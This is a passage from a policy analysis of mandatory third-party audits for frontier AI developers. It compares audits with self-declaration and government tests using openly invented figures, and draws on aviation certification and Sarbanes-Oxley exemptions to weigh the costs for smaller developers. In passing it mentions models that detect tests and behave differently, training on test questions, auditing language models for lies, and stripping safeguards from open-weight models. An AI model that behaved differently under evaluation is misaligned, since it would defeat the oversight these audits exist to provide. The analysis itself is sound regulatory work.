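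Developers sometimes publish facts that embarrass them, as OpenAI did when it admitted that its internal monitoring was inadequate. But a regulator can't know in advance which developers are candid, so the rule also has to work for those that aren't.

### What outsiders can learn without an audit

Much of the information needed to judge a developer's safety is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems. For example, if a developer reports in a system card that its model passed a test of hacking ability, readers see the passing score but not any earlier attempts that the developer discarded.

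Yet people without an auditor's access have exposed several serious problems. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on documents OpenAI had published, and Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI confirmed its role. Without inspecting OpenAI's release records, AISI measured how often Astra attacked simulated targets.

These discoveries depended partly on luck, and a company more secretive than OpenAI would have escaped the Midas Project's complaint. An auditor can look for a broken promise whether or not the company has disclosed it. The premise is therefore roughly right about a developer's conduct but too strong about its models' behaviour, which testers can often study without seeing the company's files.

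The premise also gives no reason to prefer private audit firms to the state. A government inspector who examines Large's records and states whether the company kept its promises is carrying out an audit in the sense used here. The inspector doesn't need Large's fees, because the state pays their salary.

Government inspection has weaknesses too. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) criticises a plan for federal review that industry executives would have helped to design, and argues that a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight. It also notes that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, which makes it hard for a government to hire inspectors who can understand what a developer shows them. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise.

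### Comparing the routes with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what another form of proof would need to match an audit. All the figures are invented, because nobody has measured the relevant error rates for AI developers.

Suppose 80 of 100 developers comply with a requirement. A regulator who knows nothing else about a developer should be 80% confident that it complies. The regulator then learns whether the developer has passed a particular check.

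If 80 of 100 developers meet the safety requirements, and an audit passes 95% of those 80 and 30% of the other 20, then 76 compliant developers and 6 non-compliant ones pass. A developer that passes therefore has about a 93% chance (76 out of 82) of being compliant.

Under self-declaration, 99% of compliant developers pass, and the rest fail because of mistakes in the paperwork. Of non-compliant developers, 80% also pass, and the rest fail because they are unwilling to sign a false statement. If 80 of 100 developers are compliant, an average of 95.2 pass, of which 79.2 are compliant and 16 are not. About 83% of those who pass are therefore compliant, so a self-declaration raises the regulator's confidence by only three points, from 80%.

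Now suppose the regulator also requires a government test, which 97% of compliant developers and 40% of non-compliant ones pass. If the test's errors are independent of the declaration's, 76.8 of the 79.2 compliant developers that made a declaration pass the test, as do 6.4 of the 16 non-compliant ones. Confidence rises to 92%, almost the same as for the audit.

Independence here means that developers who sign false declarations are no better than other non-compliant developers at passing the test. This could easily be untrue. If a company trained its model on likely test questions, the results might mislead both the government's testers and the company's own staff, who would then sign the declaration in good faith. If 70% of the non-compliant developers that made a declaration pass the test, that is 11.2 developers instead of 6.4, and confidence falls to 87%.

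| Evidence | Compliant developers that pass (of 80) | Non-compliant developers that pass (of 20) | Chance that a developer that passed complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 76 | 6 | 93% |
| Self-declaration | 79.2 | 16 | 83% |
| Self-declaration and government test, independent errors | 76.8 | 6.4 | 92% |
| Self-declaration and government test, related errors | 76.8 | 11.2 | 87% |

With these numbers, the combination matches the audit only if the test passes fewer than about 38% of the non-compliant developers that made a declaration. A regulator would struggle to establish that. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that today's evaluation methods are not nearly good enough to guarantee that AI systems behave well, so it may be optimistic to assume that a test would catch six in ten non-compliant developers.

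But the audit's figures may be optimistic too. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter when 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. An equally lenient AI audit would pass 17.6 of the 20 non-compliant developers, and a pass would justify only 81% confidence that a developer complies, slightly less than the self-declaration gives. So the premise that nothing else matches an audit holds only if the audit is good enough.

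Which evidence is better depends on the requirement as much as on the error rates. If the requirement concerns conduct, such as running every promised test before release, compliant and non-compliant developers may be equally likely to pass a government test of the model. A pass would then leave confidence at the 83% that the declaration provided. If the requirement is that a model must not help amateurs make biological weapons, a well-designed government test might be better evidence than an audit of the company's files.

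The premise is therefore most plausible for requirements about conduct, the kind the Illinois audit covers, and least plausible for requirements about a model's safety. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended public disclosure, incident reporting and legal protection for outside evaluators together. Combining them makes sense if each provides evidence the others miss, but the recommendation does not show that any of them could replace an audit.

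### What happens when developers can choose

If the law accepts both audits and self-declarations, developers won't choose between them at random. Suppose all 20 non-compliant developers and 40 of the 80 compliant ones choose the declaration, while the other 40 choose the audit.

Of the 20 non-compliant developers, 16 now pass, compared with 6 when everyone needed an audit. On average 39.6 of the 40 compliant developers that make declarations also pass. The regulator can therefore be 71% confident that a developer whose declaration succeeds is compliant (39.6 divided by 55.6). This is lower than the 80% the regulator started with, because non-compliant developers prefer declarations to audits.

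In this example, every developer that chooses an audit is compliant, so the regulator learns more from the choice than from the audit's result. The regulator could leave those 40 developers alone and concentrate on the other 60. Customers could also treat the choice as evidence of compliance, which would give compliant developers a reason to switch to the audit. If only 10 compliant developers still made declarations, a successful declaration would justify 38% confidence that the developer was compliant.

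This is the best answer to the worry about easy routes, but it works only if the law lets people act on what a developer's choice reveals. If a successful declaration creates a strong presumption of compliance, the 16 non-compliant developers have the same legal protection as everyone else, and a regulator can do little with its suspicions. Non-compliant developers could also imitate the honest ones by choosing the audit, which 30% of non-compliant developers pass. And it would be unfair to infer that a developer like Small is non-compliant if it avoided the audit only because of the price.

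Letting developers choose how to prove compliance does harm mainly when one route is much easier to pass than another. Suppose the alternative to an audit is a declaration plus a government test, with independent errors. Even if all 20 non-compliant developers took that route, an average of 6.4 would pass, compared with 6 under an audit.

However, two equally strict routes can let through more non-compliant developers than either would alone if a developer that fails one can try the other. In the example, 70% of non-compliant developers fail the audit and 68% fail the combination of declaration and test. If the errors are independent, only about 48% fail both, so about 10 of the 20 eventually pass one of the two routes.

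An audit-only rule has the same problem, because a developer can still look for a lenient auditor. AI policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that government certification did not keep the credit rating agencies of the 2000s strict. An agency that refused a bank the top rating would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for inaccurate ratings took many years and never threatened the agencies' survival.

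A lawmaker who worries that developers will take the easiest route therefore has to control the choice of auditor as well. Otherwise, under an audit-only rule, auditors could compete for clients by being lenient. The public would find that harder to see than a developer's decision to self-declare instead of being audited, because two favourable audit reports may look the same even if one auditor was much stricter.

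### Whether there are enough auditors

The last premise isn't true yet, because only a few organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside and none has completed a full audit. Supporters can reply that demand for audits would create the supply, and that inspectors have appeared quickly before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, and how it grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect vehicles and certify medical devices.

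The comparison is more encouraging about the number of auditors than about their skill. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler, so the association only had to send competent people to look. AI auditors have no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe, and recruiting more of them will not produce one. The California Assembly committee similarly concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for who may conduct them and what standards apply, rather than a lack of interest.

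A shortage of auditors would do more damage under an audit-only rule than under the alternatives. Suppose 12 developers each need an audit by December, but competent auditors can complete only eight. The other four developers would break the law, however safe their models were, unless the regulator accepted weaker audits. The regulator would face strong pressure to accept them, since it might otherwise have to stop four large companies from operating. Under an audit-or-equivalent rule, some of the 12 could show that they meet the requirements in another way until more auditors were available.

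Proposals for more demanding audits would make the shortage of auditors worse. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the committee, the bill would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year to check their compliance and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Such an audit would be much more useful than one that checks compliance alone, but far fewer people can do it.

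### Whether a favourable audit should be enough

Even if the lawmaker solved all these problems and every developer had a good audit, collecting more evidence would still help, based on the invented numbers. If the government test follows the audit and its errors are independent of the audit's, it passes 73.7 of the 76 compliant developers that passed the audit and 2.4 of the 6 non-compliant ones. Confidence that a developer is compliant rises from 93% after passing the audit to 97% after passing both.

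Requiring both checks would stop between three and four more non-compliant developers than an audit alone, but it would also wrongly fail about six compliant developers instead of four. That seems worthwhile when the possible harm is a catastrophe. The regulator can also reduce these wrongful failures by treating a failed test as a reason to investigate instead of an automatic finding against the developer.

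A company that has paid for an audit and passed it reasonably wants to be certain that it can release its model, and its investors will want the same certainty. If every finding remains open to challenge, the audit is worth less to the company, which may then resist spending more than the minimum on it.

The law can offer certainty about a narrower question by treating a favourable audit as strong proof that Large ran its promised tests last year. Large would not have to prove its past conduct repeatedly, and regulators could still act on new evidence that its current model is dangerous.

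### How aviation judges equivalence

Aviation regulators have long had to decide when an alternative to the usual solution is good enough. They use two main procedures, one for departures from a design rule and one for different ways of proving that an aircraft or airline meets a rule.

US regulations allow the FAA to certify an aircraft that does not comply with a particular safety rule if other features provide an "equivalent level of safety". Suppose a rule requires a mechanical lock on a door and a manufacturer wants to use an electronic one. The manufacturer identifies the rule, describes the features that make up for the missing mechanical lock and submits evidence that they work. If FAA engineers agree, the agency records its finding and reasons in a memorandum. The finding covers only that rule and that design, and the aircraft must still meet every other rule.

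An alternative means of compliance is a different way of showing that the same rule has been met. Aviation authorities publish guidance on accepted methods, and FAA circulars commonly describe the recommended method as acceptable but not the only one. In the EU, an airline that wants to use a different method must first describe it fully, show that it still satisfies the rule and get the authority's approval. The FAA has a similar procedure for airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct a known danger. An operator can propose another solution but can't use it until the FAA agrees.

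Replacing an AI audit with a safety case and a government test would be closer to aviation's alternative means of compliance, because the developer's duty would stay the same and only the proof would change. In both aviation procedures, the applicant has to justify the alternative, and a public authority decides whether to accept it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act roughly follows this pattern by letting developers show "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

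Aviation regulators have an important advantage over AI regulators because they can often quantify safety. Under guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic system failure is acceptable only if it is extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of two locks and compare them with each other and with this target. Regulators can also check their earlier judgements against decades of accident records.

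Even so, the procedure works only as well as the regulator understands the product. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it. An AI regulator that didn't understand a developer's safety case could similarly approve a weak alternative.

### Conditions for an alternative to an AI audit

The calculations and the aviation procedures together suggest five conditions that an alternative should meet before a regulator accepts it in place of an audit.

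Any alternative to an audit must cover the same requirement as the audit. A test of a developer's model can't replace an audit of whether the developer kept its promises. If a law has one requirement about conduct and another about safety, the regulator should decide separately for each whether the alternative is equivalent to an audit.

**An alternative must have error rates comparable to an audit's.** The regulator has to estimate how often the alternative would pass a non-compliant developer, and one way is to plant known faults. Suppose Large lets the regulator insert 20 false approvals into a copy of its release records. An auditor finds 14 of them, and a team using another method finds 10. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. With only a few frontier developers to study, such comparisons will stay rough for years, so a cautious regulator would demand a clear margin.

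If a developer offers several kinds of evidence instead of an audit, their errors must be independent. Three reports add little if they all rely on the same test logs from the developer. A regulator should ask what would make all the evidence fail at once. If Large's declaration, its safety case and the government's test all assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, a model that can detect tests could undermine all three.

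**The regulator must approve any alternative to an audit in advance.** The developer should commit to a route before it knows the results, and should have to disclose any failed attempt. Otherwise it could fail an audit and then switch to a safety case. Early approval also protects the developer from spending a year on evidence that the regulator won't accept.

**The regulator must be able to demand an audit even when a developer has used another accepted form of proof.** This power matters most when warning signs appear, such as an incident, a whistleblower's complaint or a test result that contradicts the developer's claims. Random audits would help less. If the regulator audited a random quarter of the 16 non-compliant developers that passed by self-declaration, it would examine four and catch about three, leaving about 13 undetected. But no developer could be sure of avoiding an audit,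 which would make self-declaration less attractive.

An alternative that met all five conditions would remove most of the reasons for accepting only audits. Meeting them would be difficult at present, especially for requirements about a developer's conduct. Much of the evidence for those is inside the company, and an assessor who examined it thoroughly would in effect be doing an audit.

### Where companies and advocates stand

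Most of the companies and groups in this debate now accept some outside assessment. They disagree about whether it should be compulsory, who should set the standards and what should follow from a favourable result.

Anthropic's position has become much stricter. According to the Assembly committee, in 2024 Anthropic expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing, but thought it wasn't yet clear which standards were appropriate. By June 2026 Dario Amodei thought the risks had become real enough to justify binding tests and audits. Since Anthropic would not give compliant developers immunity under state law, its position is closest to an audit-plus rule.

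OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Trahan and Obernolte that would embed outside evaluators in frontier companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois audit law, but FedScoop reports that OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Supporting both is consistent if OpenAI wants clear duties in exchange for legal protection, but the combination would protect the public less than an audit law with full liability.

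The two companies and Google have also discussed a shared testing body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prompted these talks. Hassabis proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. A single body would prevent developers from choosing lenient auditors, but if the companies controlled its budget or board, it could be lenient with all of them.

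AVERI aims to make audits of frontier AI effective and universal. It praised the California panel for combining government minimum standards with independent verification, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). It also wants the rules to cover any company that invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue, because a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. AVERI would gain influence from compulsory audits, but its proposals don't treat audits as sufficient. Brundage and colleagues also call for continuous monitoring and a separate body to audit the auditors.

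The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, wrote in August 2025 that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it, and that they aren't the only way to build confidence. Its reasons were that a company's own staff know its systems best, few outsiders can do rigorous work, and the lack of technical standards makes assessments hard to compare. The Forum suggested that a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. That is sensible if the developer has judged its model's abilities correctly, but a developer that underestimates them would get a limited check when it needs a thorough one.

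The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, object more to particular audit laws than to audits themselves. They want auditors to have professional credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality and follow recognised standards. The Chamber doubted that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 could judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and transport, and legislators later removed the commission. TechNet warned that developers could face conflicting standards in different states, citing similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. Both objections support common standards and mutual acceptance of audits, but neither shows that a developer's own evidence would be as reliable as an audit.

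The Center for Democracy and Technology favours outside assessment, but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Miranda Bogen, who directs its AI Governance Lab, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast. Most industry proposals also concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass its audit even if its product discriminated against job applicants. These concerns count against treating a favourable audit as sufficient proof of safety.

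Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has done much to develop the idea of licensed private verifiers, including a version she set out with Jack Clark of Anthropic in 2023. In Scholl's summary of this proposal and a related one from the nonprofit Fathom, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check for them. Developers that opt in gain partial protection from some lawsuits. Supporters hope that competing verifiers will develop better tests faster than a government could. Of the positions described here, this comes closest to letting a favourable audit settle the matter, because certification would bring legal protection. Scholl argues that verifiers would compete on speed and cost instead of safety. He also notes that Fathom's version omits an important part of Hadfield and Clark's, the power of private organisations to impose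 substantial penalties on developers.

Hadfield also advised on California's November 2026 recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would make verification compulsory. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature, beginning in January, to put their main elements into law, according to the Governor of California. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI welcomed the recommendations but noted that they let the legislature decide who selects and pays the auditors.

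## What each rule does to smaller developers

Under both an audit-only and an audit-plus rule, a compulsory audit costs a small developer a much larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. Lawmakers often exempt small companies for this reason. Such an exemption is easier to defend for financial audits than for AI audits, because a developer with almost no revenue can have a very capable model. Giving that developer a cheaper or subsidised audit is safer than exempting it.

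### Three kinds of small developer

A developer can be small in its revenue, in the computing power it uses for training, or in what its model can do. Four invented developers show how a company can be small in one of these ways but not in another. Two are Large and Small from the earlier examples. The third, Newcomer, has raised $1 billion from investors to train its own frontier model and has not sold anything yet. The fourth is a bank that trained a modest model to detect fraud.

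| Developer | Annual revenue | Computing power used for training | Capability of its model | Audit in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $5 billion | More than 10^26 operations | Among the best | Yes |
| Newcomer | None | More than 10^26 operations | Among the best | No |
| Small | $10 million | Little of its own, on top of an open-weight model | Some months behind the best | No |
| The bank | $50 billion | Far less than 10^26 operations | Weak outside its narrow task | No |

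Illinois exempts Newcomer because it has no revenue, although its model may be as dangerous as Large's. Newcomer could easily pay for an audit. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A $2 million audit would add 1.4%. Any company that trains a model of this size from scratch can probably afford an audit, so the revenue threshold mostly exempts companies that don't need an exemption.

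Illinois also uses the previous year's revenue, which delays the audit requirement for companies that grow quickly. If Newcomer earned nothing in 2028 and $2 billion in 2029, it would not need an audit until 2030.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk does not depend on a developer's revenue. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. But computing power is a poor measure of what companies like Small can build, because they can cheaply modify an open-weight model and keep nearly all of its abilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a model developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than Small would use.

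Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. A company can look up its revenue, whereas measuring a capability such as hacking requires testing the model, and a developer that wants to stay below a threshold has no reason to test thoroughly.

### What an audit costs

If every developer had to pay $2 million for an audit, the fee would be 0.04% of Large's revenue, 0.4% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold and 20% of Small's. If Small keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the audit would cost it two years' profit.

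This comparison is too harsh, because Small's audit would take less work. Small has fewer employees to interview, fewer records to sample and no large training run to examine. But some of the work doesn't depend on the company's size. To check if a model can hack into a bank, an auditor has to run much the same tests whether the developer employs 20 people or 20,000.

A full audit of a frontier developer has no actual price yet. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is 3% to 6% of Small's revenue. A moderate audit would cost Small 10% or more of its revenue.

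Most of that money would probably go to staff. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI took 24 person-months, which would cost $500,000 if a specialist costs $250,000 a year. Running standard tests is much cheaper. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives April 2025 estimates of $197 to run Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 to run it on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. For GAIA Level 3, a set of hard tasks for AI assistants, the estimates for the same two models are $1,265 and $9.37.

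These costs can rise quickly for difficult tasks and expensive models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, on a single model can cost thousands of dollars. It also finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has stayed level or risen, even though the price of any given level of performance has fallen sharply. These costs are a serious obstacle for a small academic group that wants to test ten models on five benchmarks, but a few thousand dollars is a minor expense for Small compared with an auditor's time.

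### Auditing the financial controls of small companies

The closest natural experiment on exempting small companies comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that the same person can't both approve and record a payment. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls too.

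Many small companies are exempt from section 404(b) but not from section 404(a), so they make a self-declaration without the audit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, explains the exemptions in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares never had to comply with section 404(b), because regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement until Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. The revenue limit for that exemption is now $1.235 billion.

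Companies just above and just below the $75 million line are otherwise much alike, so economists could usefully compare them. American companies below the line could delay all of section 404. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this difference to estimate that compliance raised audit fees by 86% in 2004, or about $528,000 for a company with an average market value of $135 million. Companies that complied reported their earnings more conservatively, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies on balance.

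Jenny McCallen and three other accounting researchers studied whether complying with section 404(b) became cheaper with practice, as its supporters expected, for companies with $25 million to $125 million in publicly held shares between 2004 and 2015. They reported on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that compliance raised audit fees by an estimated 50% and general overheads by 25%. The extra costs shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly their early levels from 2011, when regulators were paying more attention to how auditors tested controls.

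GAO found a smaller increase in more recent data. When companies lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. These figures suggest that many of the companies were already paying well over $1 million for audits, so they were probably larger than the ones Iliev studied. GAO warns that its sample of 98 companies doesn't represent all listed companies. One small biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

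Smaller companies paid less for audits in total but more in proportion to their size. According to Fox News, GAO reported in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, about nine times the 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. In the invented example, the burden on Small is 500 times the burden on Large because every company pays the same price, whereas real audit prices rise with company size.

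### What the exemption saved and what it lost

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of them reported that their controls were effective when they weren't, and then failed to fix them. The paper estimates that this reduced their operating performance by $719 million, nearly twice the savings. It also estimates that if auditors had exposed the ineffective controls, these companies' market value would have fallen by $935 million sooner. The $935 million measures a delayed fall in value, so adding it to the $719 million would overstate the loss, though people who bought shares before the fall still paid too much.

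Shareholders of every exempt company gained from lower fees, while the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported. About 9.3% of exempt companies that claimed effective controls had ineffective ones, according to a summary of the research on the law blog freewritings.law (2018). Auditor attestation would have reduced this to 5.8%, removing a little over a third of the false claims.

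McCallen and her colleagues looked at whether companies later had to correct their accounts, and found no evidence that complying with section 404(b) made the accounts more reliable. They studied only companies near the threshold and used different measures of quality from Ge and colleagues, so both results could be right. GAO cites a study of companies that later corrected their accounts, which found that auditors had warned of bad controls at only 34% of them and given the rest a favourable opinion.

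Some evidence also suggests that self-assessment helps small companies. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies worth less than $150 million. After exempt companies had to start publishing their managers' assessments, their risk of material misstatements fell more than at the smaller companies that also needed an auditor's opinion. The exempt companies may have had more room to improve, since the others had already been complying for several years.

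These results make a moderately good case for exempting small companies from audits of their accounts. The case for exempting small AI developers is weaker because the losses can fall on outsiders. Investors in a small listed company know that it is exempt, can demand a lower share price in return, and cannot lose more than they invested. If Newcomer's model helps somebody attack a hospital, the patients had no say in whether Newcomer saved $2 million on an audit, and the damage could be many times the company's value.

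### Waiting for an assessor

Small companies may also have to wait longer for an audit. The EU's Medical Device Regulation tightened the rules for devices such as implants and made the auditors, called notified bodies, reapply for permission to assess them. When it took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had permission, compared with more than 50 under the old system. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. More than 21,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024.

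In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, a trade group, 15% to 30% of small and medium-sized manufacturers had no notified body under the new rules. MedTech Europe wanted looser deadlines, so it had an interest in this result, but there is a clear reason why small manufacturers would struggle to find one. A notified body can use what it learns about a large manufacturer to assess 50 devices, whereas a start-up with one device takes nearly as long to learn about and pays far less.

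The EU responded in March 2023 by giving existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk. This helped established manufacturers, but a start-up with a new device still needed a certificate before it could sell anything, even though start-ups had the least money to survive a delay.

Illinois is unlikely to have this problem on the same scale, because only a few developers are large enough to need an audit. But suppose the state extended the requirement to cover 100 small developers as well as 12 large ones, and auditors could complete 20 audits a year. If the large developers paid more and went first, only eight small ones would get an audit in the first year. Under an audit-only or audit-plus rule, the other 92 would be breaking the law because no auditor was available.

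### When an audit helps a small company

An audit can also help an unknown company compete. A hospital choosing between Large and Small may pick Large because the name is familiar, even if Small's product is safer. A favourable report from a respected auditor gives the hospital a reason to trust Small. Large gains less from the same report because it already has a reputation.

The accounting evidence somewhat supports this. GAO reviewed studies that found that newly listed companies allowed to disclose less had to sell their shares more cheaply relative to their later price, which suggests that investors wanted compensation for the uncertainty. Representatives of two credit rating agencies told GAO that they would have more confidence in an exempt company's accounts if it voluntarily had its controls audited. A representative of another agency said a voluntary audit might not affect the company's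 rating.

AI developers could see a similar effect with insurers and public buyers. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both for the average risk or cover neither. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, particularly for fields such as health and defence, and to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

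An optional-audit rule suits this purpose well. Small can buy a $300,000 audit when it expects the audit to win it a contract worth more than that, and skip the audit otherwise. The rule's weakness is that developers with the most to hide can also skip the audit.

How much an audit-or-equivalent rule helps small companies depends largely on how the law defines the alternatives. If a regulator accepts any "adequate" evidence, the developer has to write a safety case, defend it and perhaps negotiate for months. Large can give that job to 20 lawyers and safety researchers, while Small may have to give it to the engineer who runs its servers. Small could find a standard audit at a known price much easier. A fixed alternative, such as a government test with a published pass mark, would help Small more than a rule that accepts any adequate evidence.

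Small companies also need a say in the standards, or they may face procedures that make sense only for a company with thousands of employees. An earlier version of California's SB 813 reserved one seat on its proposed commission for an AI business with fewer than 100 workers, according to the Assembly committee. The final law, as posted on GovBuddy, only requires the state agency to consult startups, among others, "as appropriate".

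### Open-weight models and the $500 million threshold

A revenue threshold could leave considerable risk unaddressed, because companies with little revenue may also have dangerous models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. On that estimate, if Large releases a model in January, Small can download an open-weight model about as capable in May. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so Small's product would easily qualify.

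An annual audit of Large would be too slow to deal with this. If the auditor reports each March on the previous calendar year, the report on the January model arrives ten months after an open-weight equivalent became available. Anyone can download the equivalent and try to remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies.

Auditing Small would not solve the problem either, since a criminal can download the same model without involving Small. An audit of Small is useful only for examining the risks Small adds. Small may have trained the model on data that makes it better at hacking, weakened its refusals, connected it to customers' bank accounts, or offered it to a million people who would never have downloaded it themselves. Many small developers do none of these things, so a safety auditor would find little at, for example, a company that trains an open-weight model to answer questions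 about dishwashers.

Examining an open-weight model is most useful before publication, when the publisher can still decide to keep the weights private. A law with a revenue threshold does not require this examination if the publisher earns too little. The law may also be ineffective if the publisher is abroad, as the makers of many leading open-weight models are, because Illinois would have trouble enforcing an audit duty against a company in China.

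The lag gives everyone else some warning. If a January test shows that Large's model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals have about four months to fix them before an open-weight model can do the same. This works only if someone tests Large's model promptly and tells the hospitals. The four-month figure is an average across many abilities, and the gap could be shorter or longer for hacking or biology.

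### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the small developer's costs | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption below a threshold | Removes them | Everything an audit would have found, including at capable developers with low revenue |
| Lighter audit | Perhaps $300,000 instead of $2 million | Problems that take deeper access or more time to find |
| Public or pooled funding | Moves them to taxpayers or larger developers | None, if the auditor does the same work |
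| One audit for several laws | Avoids paying twice | Little if the laws ask the same questions |
| Reliance on the upstream developer's evidence | Limits the audit to what the small developer changed | Faults that the upstream developer missed or hid |
| EU concessions | Lower fees, simpler paperwork and help from officials | Depends on what the simpler procedure omits |

**Exemptions** are the cheapest remedy but lose the most evidence. They also give companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that companies near the $75 million threshold temporarily reduced their market value in the quarters when regulators measured it, partly by making their earnings look worse. This was more likely at companies with powerful chief executives. An AI developer could similarly stop training just short of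 10^26 operations. Hiding revenue in a sister company would be harder, because Illinois counts affiliates' revenue too.

**Lighter audits** keep some of the evidence a full audit would provide. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates three kinds of audit and finds that what an auditor can safely leave out depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was.

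More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's response to a different input as its real answer. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, while more queries and computing power helped modestly.

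Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade one resource for another. A regulator could use this to make some audits of small developers cheaper. In an audit for discrimination, for example, it could accept a large number of queries in place of secure access to the company's servers. That substitution would be a mistake if the regulator suspected cheating. The researchers used simple classifiers for the first two tasks, and none of the tasks involved company records, so the results are of little help in deciding how to shorten an audit of a developer's conduct.

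Lighter standards may also save less money than intended. In 2007 American regulators simplified the standard for auditing financial controls. *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that smaller companies still paid proportionately more afterwards.

**Public or pooled funding** is the only remedy here that can keep all the evidence. Limited audits of 20 capable small developers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Six companies the size of Large could cover that with a levy of 0.02% of their revenue, or $1 million each. CalMatters reported that the California panel's proposals included a surcharge on audit fees. This would make audits more expensive, although small developers might be able to use the computing service it funded.

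**Using one audit for several laws** matters more as more states act. Virginia has told officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). If three states each required Small to buy a separate $300,000 audit, it would spend 9% of its revenue on audits, compared with 3% if all three accepted the same one. SB 813 already encourages California's agency to accept audits from elsewhere. The drawback of sharing an audit is that a careless auditor would mislead all three states, with no second audit to reveal the mistake.

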